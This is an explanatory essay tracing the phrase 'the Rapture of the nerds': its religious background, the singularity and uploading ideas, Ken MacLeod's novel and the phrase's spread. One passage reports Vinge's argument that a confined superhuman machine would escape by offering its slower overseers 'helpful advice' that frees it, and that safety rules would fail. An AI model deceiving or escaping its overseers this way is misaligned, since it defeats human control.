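# "The Rapture of the Nerds": Origin, Spread and Effects of a Phrase

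## What do "Rapture" and "singularity" mean?

"The Rapture of the nerds" is a joking name for the technological singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence brings change too fast and too great for people to foresee. The phrase likens people who look forward to that point, many of whom hope to live on inside computers, to Christians who expect Jesus to lift them off the earth before the world ends. People usually credit the phrase to Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. It joins ideas from two fields that seldom meet, evangelical Protestantism and the overlap between computer science and science fiction.

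### The Rapture

Many evangelical Protestants believe in the Rapture, an event before or during the end times in which Christ will take living believers up from the earth. Almond (2025), in *What is the rapture*, writes that believers expect Christ to come down from heaven to the sky at any moment. The key text is Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians (4:16–17), which promises that the dead in Christ will rise first, and that believers still alive will then join them in the clouds "to meet the Lord in the air". The word "rapture" does not appear in the Bible (AP, 2025). It comes from a verb meaning to seize or carry off, which the Latin Bible uses in this passage.

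The Rapture isn't in the Book of Revelation either, though most people would look for it there. According to Humanities' *The Rise of Rapture Horror Culture* (2022), believers built the doctrine by combining the Thessalonians passage with a promise in Revelation to keep the faithful from a coming "hour of trial" and a passage in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, where the dead rise "imperishable" and everyone changes "in the twinkling of an eye". The Corinthians passage is the source of the new body, which the joke also depends on.

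After the Rapture, in the usual version, the earth goes through the Tribulation, seven years of war, famine and disaster under a world ruler called the Antichrist. The people left behind must worship him and take his mark or face persecution and death. Christ then returns with his saints, wins the battle of Armageddon and reigns for a thousand years before the last judgement.

For most of Christian history nobody taught this sequence. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most American evangelicals expected the church to struggle through tribulation into a blessed millennium, with Christ returning only at the end of it. Christian History Institute's *Caught up to meet Jesus in the clouds* gives the main credit for the change to John Nelson Darby (1800–1882), a clergyman who left the Church of Ireland for a dissenting group, the Brethren. Darby held that God had made earthly promises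 to Israel and heavenly promises to the church, and that readers of the Bible must keep the two apart. A prophecy in the Book of Daniel gives Israel a timetable of seventy "weeks". Darby thought the count had stopped after week 69, when Israel rejected Jesus as Messiah, and would stay paused for the whole age of the church. The church had to leave before the seventieth week, the Tribulation, could begin, and he found its departure in Thessalonians.

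Darby wrote a great deal but not very clearly, so others popularised his scheme. The preacher Dwight L. Moody and others spread it through North American prophecy conferences and camp meetings, and in 1909 Cyrus Scofield put it into the notes of a widely used study Bible. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* followed in 1970 and has sold over 28 million copies by Almond's count. Lindsey promised that believers would travel to a glorious place "without benefit of science, space suits, or interplanetary rockets", whereas the joke about nerds imagines a Rapture brought about by science.

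By the 1990s the idea had reached American bumper stickers. Weber's *If The Rapture Occurs, This Magazine Will Be Blank*, a January 1993 review of a book by the historian Paul Boyer, quotes one: "If the rapture occurs, this car will be driverless." People were already making fun of it. In *On the Freeway, the End Is Always Near*, from August 1992, Lehman, a reader of the Los Angeles Times, proposed that believers keep a "designated sinner" in the car at all times. Boyer put the committed core of prophecy believers at perhaps 8 million Americans, with millions more who thought the Bible held a plan for the future but were hazy on the details. He also cited a 1983 Gallup poll in which 62 percent of respondents had "no doubts" that Jesus would return to earth, a much broader belief than the Rapture.

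In 1995, Tim LaHaye and Jerry B. Jenkins published *Left Behind*, a thriller about the people who remain after the Rapture. By early 1999 the series had reached its fifth book and sold nearly 3.5 million copies, according to Christianity Today's *Apocalyptic Sales Out of This World* (1999), and it had begun to sell in ordinary bookshops as well as Christian ones. *The Cassini Division* came out in the middle of this boom.

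### The singularity

The idea behind the singularity is older than the name. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he expected it to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

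The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one at least as easy to find. If each gain instead makes the next one harder to find, even with the added intelligence, progress slows down and there is no explosion. Good's definition does not settle which of these would happen.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave the event its lasting name. He prepared the paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. As Vinge pointed out, the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary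 technical progress, but Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than human essential. He defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge expected such a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would differ from people roughly as people differ from animals, and changes once thought a million years off might arrive within a century. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

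He listed four ways it might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge argued that "Intelligence Amplification", which builds on human minds, was probably easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer but admitted he could not show this. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and a mind with human evolutionary baggage might be more dangerous than one that engineers built from scratch.

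Much of Vinge's paper is about danger, which may surprise anyone who knows the singularity only through the joke. In the abstract, he predicted the end of the human era and asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome, and suggested it might not be the most frightening. He did not think people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous models. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first, because companies, armies and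 even artists were all competing.

In the best case Vinge could imagine, humans become their own successors, those who stay as they are are treated kindly, and immortality is within reach. Even this worried him, because he thought a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind that keeps growing might eventually feel little sympathy for the person it used to be. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen, for instance if single brain cells compute far more than most researchers supposed and hardware stops improving before it catches up.

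### Uploading

Uploading, which is not one of Vinge's four routes, means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs as software. The best-known account is in *Mind Children* (1988), where Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the operation as if the reader were undergoing it.

The patient lies awake under local anaesthetic while a robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the top few millimetres of tissue and record the signals passing through it. From these measurements the surgeon writes a program that imitates the layer, runs it on a computer with the same inputs the living cells are receiving, and corrects it until its outputs match theirs. While the patient presses a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the living layer and the program takes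 its place. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue. The surgeon then repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty.

The patient's mind is now running on the computer, and the patient has never lost consciousness. The surgeon lifts out the hand and the old body dies. After a moment of dark and quiet, the patient wakes in a new artificial body, in a style the patient chose.

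If a machine scanned a brain all at once and started up a duplicate, an obvious objection would be that the duplicate is somebody else and the original has died. Moravec had the machine work layer by layer so that there would be no moment at which one person stops and another begins. He believed that a person is a pattern, and that the pattern can survive a change of material. A sceptic can fairly reply that the lack of a sharp line does not prove that nothing was lost, since a heap of sand also disappears one grain at a time. The button is also a weaker test than it seems, because a perfect imitation of the patient would report that nothing had changed whether or not anyone was still there to notice. The story further assumes that the right program is enough for a mind. According to Vinge, participants in a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines generally agreed that minds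 can exist in something other than biological tissue, but they were not a neutral audience, since the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

Uploading (copying a brain into a computer) and the singularity (machines surpassing human intelligence) are separate ideas, and either could happen without the other. The joke conflates them because the same people tended to hope for both.

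In 1993, the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of his robots. Moravec answered that it did not matter what people do, since they were going to be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel (2000), who quotes the exchange in *The Extropian Creed*, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

### The Extropians and the singularitarians

Few people held these hopes in the 1990s, and they were easy to find. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians were its libertarian wing, and most of them were American. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Max More, a philosophy student from Bristol who had moved to California, and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*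 in 1988, in 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994.

*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper The Observer, describes a meeting of programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians in a Los Angeles flat. One member, who went by Jay Prime Positive, thought he would want several bodies after uploading, at least one of them female. Max More insisted that uploading did not mean contempt for the flesh, because people would want new bodies, with something more effective than a brain inside. Until the technology arrived, many members relied on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They also wanted to travel to other galaxies and to privatise the oceans and the air.

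In its statement of principles, the movement promised to pursue all this while "avoiding religion and dogma". More's older brothers were fundamentalist Christians, to his "bemused horror", as McClellan put it.

McClellan counted only about 360 paid-up Extropians and another 500 people who followed the email list. Their institute was a room upstairs in More's flat, but they met mainly on the list, where the keenest members posted long transhumanist essays every night. Any phrase that caught on there reached several hundred people who wrote constantly and read a lot of science fiction.

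The singularitarians, who expect a technological singularity and want to help bring it about safely, grew out of this circle. Their central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 was one of the younger Extropians. The others divided their interest among robots, life extension and molecular machines, but Yudkowsky thought it best to build a computer smarter than people and have it solve the other problems. Goertzel describes Yudkowsky's plan for a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that would bring about Good's intelligence explosion by repeatedly rewriting its own code to make itself smarter. Yudkowsky ran a "Singularitarian" email list, and discussions there led to the founding of the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the plan.

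The joke sets these hopes beside the Christian ones, part by part:

| Part of the joke | In Rapture belief | In the hopes of the "nerds" |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Christ descends without warning and takes believers up, "in the twinkling of an eye" | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives and the old rules end, perhaps "in the blink of an eye" (Vinge) |
| The saved | True believers, the dead first and then the living | People who upload or amplify their minds, and the frozen dead whom future medicine revives |
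| The new body | An imperishable one | Software, with one or more artificial bodies to choose from |
| Those left behind | Everyone else, to face the Tribulation | Unaltered humans: the "stay-behinds" of Vinge, or Moravec's spent rocket stage |

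## Did Ken MacLeod coin the phrase?

MacLeod probably did not coin the phrase, if his friend Charles Stross has reported him correctly. Stross, another science fiction writer, wrote in 2012 that MacLeod says he picked it up elsewhere. But no older example has been found, so *The Cassini Division* is still the earliest known source of the joke in anything like its present wording.

### The line in the novel

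MacLeod's own wording seems to have been "the Rapture for nerds", and "of the nerds" came later. The best evidence is an enthusiastic review of the novel from 25 September 1999. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) lists the Singularity among the book's "Deep Issues" and puts the phrase straight after it, in quotation marks. Shalizi probably copied the phrase correctly, since he read closely enough to correct a name on page 82 at the end of the review.

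Shalizi did not mention who speaks the line. Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a discussion on the WELL, an online community, provides a clue. Readers there were questioning Stross and Cory Doctorow about their novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. One reader was sure he had seen the title before as a throwaway line in a book, which he guessed was by Stross. Jef Poskanzer, another member, answered that MacLeod had used it, "approximately", in *The Cassini Division*, where Ellen Ngwethu mocks the Outwarders with it.

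"Approximately" fits the slightly different wording in Shalizi's review. Poskanzer is the less reliable source because he was relying on memory fourteen years after the book came out, but nothing he remembered conflicts with the review. Ellen narrates the novel and neither man mentions a listener, so the line could be something she says aloud or an aside to the reader.

### A joke about something that has already happened

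The story takes place in the twenty-fourth century. Hundreds of years earlier, a group of people used advanced technology to turn themselves into the Outwarders, or post-humans, who are very powerful minds without human bodies. According to the publisher's description in Margins' *The Cassini Division*, they broke up Jupiter's moon Ganymede, opened a wormhole (a shortcut through space) near the planet and altered Jupiter's surface.

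Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Cassini Division* describes how the post-humans copied some people's minds by force and put the copies to work building the wormhole. The post-humans then sank into a kind of stupor and did very little for a long time.

The people who stayed human now live in the Solar Union, a socialist society of thirty billion in which tiny machines make whatever anyone needs. The Cassini Division, its elite military force, watches the post-humans from forts in orbit around Jupiter. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, explains that the post-humans can intercept radio signals and send computer viruses back along them, so the Union does all its computing with chemical and mechanical devices. He adds that the Division is also planning to strike first, against an enemy whose aims it doesn't understand.

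Ellen is a senior member of the Division and a few centuries old because of a biological treatment against ageing. When she calls the singularity a Rapture for nerds, she is scorning the people who wanted it and what they became. She can't mean that it is a fantasy, as people who repeat the joke today often do, because in her world the uploading happened, the uploaded minds became something like gods, and a moon is missing.

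The comparison with the Christian story is also flawed because MacLeod's novel reverses the moral roles. In the usual version of the Rapture, the good people leave and the evil stays on earth with the Antichrist, but in the novel the people who left are the danger and those they left behind have built a utopia.

Glenn thinks the novel's central question is whether an uploaded mind like an Outwarder's is a faster, superhuman person or "just a sentient virus". The answer determines whether the planned attack would be self-defence against machines or the killing of an entire people. Shalizi finished the book with no idea whether Ellen was humanity's saviour, the worst mass murderer in history, or both.

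### Ellen's own creed

Ellen mocks the Outwarders from inside her own belief system, which the novel calls the "true knowledge". Shalizi returned to it in a long essay, *The free development of each is the condition of the war of all against all* (2015), which quotes Ellen's account. In that account, Japanese and Korean bonded labourers invented the true knowledge in a privately run camp. Their employers had banned twentieth-century philosophy and science from the library, so the workers had only battered copies of older authors, among them Marx, Nietzsche, Darwin and the egoist philosopher Max Stirner. They treated these books, with some irony, as the last word in modern thought.

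From this reading and their own lives they built a kind of socialism that expects nothing good of human nature. Its argument is roughly that life survives by breaking down and using other matter, including other living things, so all life is aggression. Nothing matters except to somebody. You are free to do whatever you have the power to do, and might makes right. But people who share an interest are stronger together than apart, and the united working class is stronger than anyone who might want to exploit it. So selfish people who see their own interests clearly should cooperate, and the Solar Union is the result.

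This explains how Ellen can contemplate wiping out the post-humans without much guilt. If "good" only means good for somebody, she need only ask whether the Outwarders threaten her side. A colleague, Mary-Lou Smith, asks her why beings more powerful and intelligent than people should be expected to be worse than people. Ellen answers with her most basic conviction: "Because good means good for us!" Mary-Lou then asks who "us" is. She argues that humans and post-humans are all machines with minds in a mindless universe, and that whenever two groups can work together they become an "us".

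Shalizi thinks Ellen loses this argument, and by her own principles she does. Under the true knowledge, she should join forces with the powerful wherever their interests and hers can be made to agree, and nobody in the story is more powerful than the post-humans. She can escape this conclusion only if she can destroy them, which would leave no power to join or fear. Her hostility therefore goes further than her philosophy requires. Shalizi suggests that the whole plot arguably follows from her taking one part of that philosophy too far.

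The creed also sounds much like a religion. Shalizi picks out Ellen's remark that it "struck home with the force of a revelation". Goodreads' *The Cassini Division Quotes*, which readers compile, includes the line "On this rock we had built our church", an echo of Jesus's words to Peter in Matthew's Gospel. (Shalizi's long quotation of the same passage lacks that sentence, so its accuracy depends on the reader who typed it in.) Ellen goes on to boast that her people have replaced piety with immortality. MacLeod presumably meant readers to notice that Ellen, who accuses the nerds of having a Rapture, has a revelation and a cure for old age herself.

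### How much of this did MacLeod believe?

MacLeod agreed with Ellen's ethics, at least in outline. "Ellen's belief is mine," he told Locus in *Morality, Mortality, Mentality* (2000). He mentioned that somebody had called her "the most evil protagonist in the universe", and he defended her. He argued that human beings are their own moral arbiters because morality depends on sympathy and solidarity, which depend on having certain emotions in common. He saw no reason for sympathy and solidarity to extend beyond the human species.

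In the same interview, though, MacLeod was gentler about the subject of her joke. He observed that most people believe their minds or souls are immortal. If religious belief in immortality died out, he thought, a scientific belief in immortality or very long life would already have replaced it, and possibly the real thing would have too. The people who had to face death as the end might turn out to be "a little blip" in history: "Maybe just us." This is close to the thought behind the phrase, that technology is taking over a hope that used to belong to religion. But MacLeod isn't sneering, and he allows that the hope may come true.

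He knew both sides of the comparison firsthand. In Salon's 1999 interview *An engine of anarchy*, he described his parents as "quite conservative and deeply religious Scottish Highlanders" who disapproved of his interest in Trotskyism. He later joined a Trotskyist group in London and then the Communist Party. He had also worked as a programmer, and he recalled noticing, long before the internet took off, that programmers talked as if their minds were going into a virtual space. He added that they knew they were changing the world and thought they were doing it by going around politics. As a lifelong socialist, he may well have found that funny, in which case "nerds" was partly a joke about his own trade.

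In *Response*, a reply to a group of critics who had written about his work, MacLeod (2015) confirmed that he had a Presbyterian upbringing and that Scottish Calvinism runs through his later novels. But the Calvinism he describes is about improving the self and the world through good works and building a kingdom on earth, whereas the Rapture takes believers off the earth. If his background shaped the line at all, it may have been by making escape look like the wrong kind of salvation, but that is a guess. He does not mention the Rapture in this piece or in either interview.

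MacLeod told Salon that he hoped the conflicts over machine intelligence in *The Cassini Division* were "satisfyingly unresolved". Ellen's line is one character's opinion, and the book gives her opponents good arguments.

### The Hard Rapture

MacLeod came back to the image in *Newton's Wake* (2004), which has a different future history. According to *Macleod's Wake*, a review of the book, Europe and the United States go to war, and in the first minutes some fairly weak AIs on the American side improve themselves until they are far beyond human. They transform the earth, then vanish into the fabric of the universe, leaving the surviving humans in the ruins. The survivors call this the Hard Rapture.

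"Hard" may come from "hard takeoff", a name for a singularity that arrives suddenly. Vinge used that term on the Extropians' email list in September 1998, in the same debate as Finney (1998). MacLeod could easily have known the term, but nothing shows that he took "hard" from it.

The religious vocabulary extends beyond the name. The machines uploaded many people during the disaster, and one faction of survivors, the Returners, wants to reclaim the earth and recover these lost "souls". Their rivals would rather leave for other planets.

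In *The Cassini Division*, "the Rapture" is an insult that one side uses against the other, and at least some of the Outwarders had chosen to go. In *Newton's Wake*, it is the usual name for a catastrophe that begins with military machines in a war. So within six years MacLeod had used the comparison both for a paradise that some people wanted and for a disaster that killed or absorbed most of humanity.

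### The evidence that he got it from someone else

After a participant in the WELL discussion credited MacLeod with the phrase, based on a newspaper article, Stross corrected him on 28 September 2012. Stross wrote that he couldn't remember the original source, but that "Ken says he acquired" the phrase elsewhere. He promised to ask MacLeod again when they next met, but warned that they would probably be in a pub and that beer impaired his memory the next day.

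Stross's 2012 account is second-hand and vague, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. He knew MacLeod personally, and he had just put the phrase on the cover of a book, so he had reason to care where it came from. Writers seldom disown a good line that everyone credits to them, so MacLeod is unlikely to have denied coining the phrase if he had coined it. In an interview circulating by June 2008, Stross had described the phrase as something MacLeod "dubbed", so the 2012 version looks like a correction he had since learned of.

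An online biography of MacLeod also says he has denied coining the phrase. It cites the web page of his essay for the magazine Aeon, *Communism failed. What about the ideal of global humanity?*, but doesn't quote him. Both reports of his denial are in other people's words, and they may not be independent of each other. A signed statement by MacLeod would be stronger evidence than both.

Even if Stross's remark is accurate, it doesn't show whether MacLeod borrowed the exact wording or only the idea. Stross gave the phrase as "the Rapture of the nerds", the title of his own book, so he may not have been thinking about the exact words. MacLeod could have heard the complete phrase somewhere and repeated it, or he could have heard a looser comparison and sharpened it into "the Rapture for nerds", in which case the wording was partly his.

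Borrowing the phrase would have been in character for MacLeod, who has been unusually open about where his ideas come from. In his answer to the critics, he said science fiction writers had long taken "some bright piece of pop sci" and developed it. He thought he had probably "pick-pocketed" many details of his libertarian planet, New Mars, from pamphlets he came across.

MacLeod could trace the origins of the true knowledge almost step by step. It began with a sentence about voting as a form of force in Robert Heinlein's novel *Starship Troopers*. Later, a mathematician at Edinburgh University, where MacLeod also worked, got in touch because he had enjoyed MacLeod's early novels. Through the mathematician's online journal, MacLeod discovered the work of Dora Marsden, an egoist writer of the 1910s. He remembered the quay at South Queensferry where he put these ideas together. He doesn't mention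 the Rapture line, but that proves little, because few writers could give a source for every joke in a book.

By MacLeod's account, in 1997 he had finished his first two novels and was still wondering where the story should go next. If he added the line while writing the third, whatever he borrowed was probably in circulation by 1997 or early 1998.

### Who else was making the comparison?

By mid-1999 the Extropians had their own version of the joke. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, reviewed three books about the future for the June issue of Red Herring, a technology business magazine. He reported that Extropians expected technology to make life very strange by the 2030s, and that they "jokingly refer to this as 'the technorapture'". The review opens with Christian bumper stickers about the Rapture, including "Beam me up, Lord".

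The word also appears on the Extropians' own list. In *The Adventures of a Transhumanist*, a parody from late 1999 in the style of an old text-based computer game, the player finds a history book from the future. On its last page, the historian sighs that people will always have fantasies about "technorapture" arriving unexpectedly.

Extropians were therefore making fun of themselves in these terms, so an outsider need not have invented the joke. But the two pieces don't show that the joke predates MacLeod's novel, because both appeared after it and Williams did not say how long the word had been around. "Technorapture" could be older than "the Rapture for nerds", or a reader of MacLeod could have made it up. It also leaves out half of the insult, since it doesn't mention nerds.

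Others came close in 1998, the year of the novel, when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from writers and scientists:

- David Brin, a science fiction novelist, placed the idea in a long line of hopes for transcendence through technology. Such hopes often come with a belief in "salvation" outside ordinary society, he wrote, and ordinary society is often unkind to "nerds".
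- Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the singularity the year before, remarked that people had heard this kind of prophecy before, in religious revelations of "End Time and Rapture".
- Max More, the founder of the Extropians' magazine, thought part of the singularity's appeal was that it joined technological excitement to the hopes of Christians who await the end of the world.

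Brin and Broderick had the nerds, the salvation and the Rapture between them, which are all the parts of the joke, but neither combined them into one phrase. Neither was a hostile critic. Brin went straight on to say he thought a singularity highly likely, and Broderick was looking forward to it.

These comments had appeared by early September, because Finney, a regular on the Extropians' list, replied on 7 September to a post that mentioned More's objections. They date from the same year as the novel, but it isn't clear which came first. MacLeod and the commenters need not have read each other. The comments are evidence that the comparison came readily to people who thought about the singularity, so somebody was bound to think of the phrase soon, and MacLeod could have heard it from someone else.

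An earlier message, posted more than a year before Ellen's joke was published, shows that some list members were already wary of looking like a sect. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, a pseudonymous post of 1 December 1996, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to present the singularity to the public. Yudkowsky said to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because the aim was to package the idea of the singularity, "not the cult phenomenon". He may have meant "cult" only in the sense of a cult film, but either way he expected the movement's image to get in the way of the idea.

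### Why a failed search settles little

General web searches find no use of the phrase before 1998. They also find no entry for it in Jesse Sheidlower's Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which traces the genre's vocabulary through dated quotations. The dictionary's editors know MacLeod's work, since their page *Ken MacLeod* has fourteen quotations from his books, for words such as "antigravity" and "cold sleep". But the dictionary is still in progress, and a joke about the singularity may not count as science fiction vocabulary.

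A bigger problem is that some of the likeliest evidence no longer exists. In June 1999 Yudkowsky learned from Harvey Newstrom, another member of the Extropians' list, that the list had once been open only to paying members and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky, who had assumed the list began in 1996, replied in *Re: Nextropians* (1999) that five years of posts by some of the most intelligent people on the planet were gone, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

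He was more or less joking, but the loss matters for this question because the list was the sort of place where such a joke might start. Newstrom recalled that members weren't allowed to copy posts to anyone outside, so a joke from the list would have spread by word of mouth or when a member reused it elsewhere, possibly without its author's name.

Later messages do survive. *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces a browsable archive of about 256,000 of them. The Twirlip message shows that the surviving record goes back at least to December 1996, so it covers the months when MacLeod was working on the novel. Searching that archive for "rapture" would be a much better test than any general web search. Finding the phrase in a message from 1997 would almost confirm Stross's story, but if the search found nothing, the phrase could still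 have come from the lost years or from somewhere else.

If MacLeod came across the phrase online, Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web, is a better guess than the Extropians' list. Salon's interviewer looked up where he spent his time online and found most of his posts in rec.arts.sf.written, a group where science fiction writers argued with their readers. Next came a group about Trotsky and, a little further down, one about libertarianism. He was therefore a regular in public groups where libertarians and fans of Vinge were likely to turn up, while there is no evidence that he was on the Extropians' list. He could just as well have heard the phrase at a convention or in a pub, in which case no archive will have a record of it.

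More than one person may have coined the phrase. Anyone in the 1990s who had seen the bumper stickers and read Vinge or Moravec could have made the connection independently, as Brin and Broderick very nearly did.

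## How did the phrase spread between 1999 and 2012?

For about five years after *The Cassini Division* came out, hardly anyone seems to have quoted the phrase in writing, apart from Shalizi in his 1999 review. It became common only after two science fiction writers used it as a title and journalists wanted a quick way to mock the singularity.

### The Extropians read the novel

The Extropians had the most reason to notice the joke, since it was about people like them, but web searches of their list's surviving archive find no early use of it. Searches of SL4, a list Yudkowsky started for people who took the singularity seriously, find none either. These searches don't cover every message, so somebody may have quoted it.

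Members did discuss the book. Hanson (2000) read the novel and sent the list a message that October, *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, in which he wrote, "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book." He thought MacLeod was accusing people like him of selfishness. He saw the Outwarders as nerds who wanted to conquer the universe for their own glory, and they reminded him of the Ferengi, the ugly, greedy traders in *Star Trek*. He admitted that list members struck outsiders as more selfish and less sexy than other people, but he didn't expect this to matter much. He thought big changes came from broad social forces, and that a few nerds taking over the world from an obscure laboratory was a fantasy.

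Hanson wrote a lot about nerds but never mentioned the Rapture. The religious comparison would not have shocked anyone on the list. In February of the same year, another member had granted that the singularity had "many of the qualities of a classic apocalyptic program", but thought the people expecting it were probably right anyway.

Damien Broderick warned Hanson that nobody could work out MacLeod's views from one novel in a series of four. Hanson answered that he only wanted to treat the book as "a critique of us" and take it to heart. At the end of the month Damien Sullivan, another member, wrote that Hanson was basically right. He said the post-humans were dangerous because they came from selfish and aggressive people, and he named the Extropians. But he pointed out that elsewhere in the series a friendly socialist machine mind had created the Solar Union, and that the first such minds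 in history were innocent. He also believed that MacLeod didn't expect real AI. He agreed with Broderick that it was hard to get a real "line" out of MacLeod, though journalists later attributed one to him.

### A borrowed title

Stross and Doctorow published a comic novella called "Jury Service" on the website SciFi.com, apparently in 2002. The WELL's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, an introduction that seems to date from 2003, places it in the previous year. They wrote a sequel, "Appeals Court", and published the two together as "The Rapture of the Nerds". Locus listed the pair under that name in January 2005, the earliest known example of "of the nerds". In a note to the sequel on his website (Doctorow and Stross 2006), Doctorow calls "The Rapture of the Nerds" "a title we nicked off of Ken McLeod", misspelling MacLeod's name.

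If they took the phrase from the novel, they changed the wording, perhaps without noticing. But they could also have heard it from MacLeod in person. Stross told Doctorow and colleagues that he and MacLeod ended up in pubs together fairly regularly, so one guess is that MacLeod said "the Rapture of the nerds" aloud, whatever he had written. Another is that the 1984 film *Revenge of the Nerds* may have influenced the wording, because it had made "of the Nerds" a familiar way to end a title.

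The new wording suits a title better because "the Rapture of the nerds" sounds like the name of an event, while "the Rapture for nerds" sounds like a version of the Rapture adapted for one group. In the sequel, the event has already happened, and the narrator calls it the "Geek Rapture". It has left behind the American evangelicals, who were waiting for the Christian Rapture.

### From fans to columnists

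In 2005 the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, and he soon became the best-known spokesman for the idea. Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which follows a family through the singularity, came out the same year. In a blog review that August, The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), the reviewer complained that an earlier book of Kurzweil's would fill anyone who wasn't a technophile with "contempt for geeks, and their Rapture too". He didn't explain the joke, so presumably he expected his readers to know it.

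That November Damien Sullivan, who had written to the Extropians, posted a long message on Usenet titled *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005). He reported "something of a Singularity backlash" and mentioned a reader who had asked for optimistic stories about the near future without a singularity. He noted in passing that people sometimes quoted MacLeod for "The Rapture for Nerds!", and objected that the novel's nerds turn out to be right, since they get their Rapture and live on as conscious minds, "not zombie programs". He also used "Technorapture", which Williams had heard as an Extropian joke in 1999, as a plain label for the most extreme kind of singularity, in which everyone on Earth uploads within hours.

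Around the same time, Doctorow wrote in an article about Kurzweil for the magazine *Asimov's* that he still didn't know whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system. He said it promised the pure and deserving "a moment of Rapture" when the flesh would fall away. He mentioned neither nerds nor MacLeod, although he had already used the phrase as a title.

Doctorow (2007) quotes the phrase in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, his column for the July 2007 issue of *Locus*. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's point that people fill the gaps in their idea of the future with the present, then compares two stories about history. In the one he calls lapsarian, the world has been getting worse since a lost paradise, and if the decline continues it must end in an apocalypse. In the other, each generation improves on the work of the last.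 That story needs an end point too, and science fiction writers have provided one, the singularity, which Doctorow calls "the apocalypse that ends the human race in rapture and joy". "Ken MacLeod calls the Singularity 'the rapture of the nerds,'" he adds, and he thinks the description apt. He ends by rejecting both stories as illusions.

Doctorow had to change Vinge's idea of the singularity a little to make the joke work. He defined it as the stage at which people can upload their minds, although uploading isn't one of Vinge's four routes. The joke needs uploading as the equivalent of going to heaven. A reader called David Harmon commented that this definition was oddly specific, and that the original point was only that some advances would have effects too sweeping to predict.

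The first reader to comment on the column asked whether it meant that Kurzweil was as deluded as the religious believers whom Richard Dawkins attacks. A few hours later Broderick, a veteran of these arguments, complained that Doctorow was repeating MacLeod's line "yet again" and said it had been amusing "the first couple of times". Most of the press did not pick up the phrase until a year later.

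The American Interest, a magazine of politics and culture, printed the phrase in the same month. *Humanity 2.0* (2007) uses the heading "The Rapture for Nerds" and, a few lines later, credits MacLeod's novel with "the rapture of the nerds", which it calls a "humorous yet telling moniker".

### June 2008

The largest cluster of uses dates from June 2008, when IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette described the hope of moving one's mind from machine to machine and never dying. He then told readers that they now knew why people also called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks", but didn't say which people called it that.

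Zorpette was as annoyed with other journalists as with Kurzweil. By then there were best-selling books about the singularity and an annual conference at Stanford, and a film was on the way. He complained of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles" in the science press. "The emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake," he wrote. He objected to the promise of everlasting life, but acknowledged that some versions of the singularity don't include it, and he thought it only a matter of time before someone built a conscious machine.

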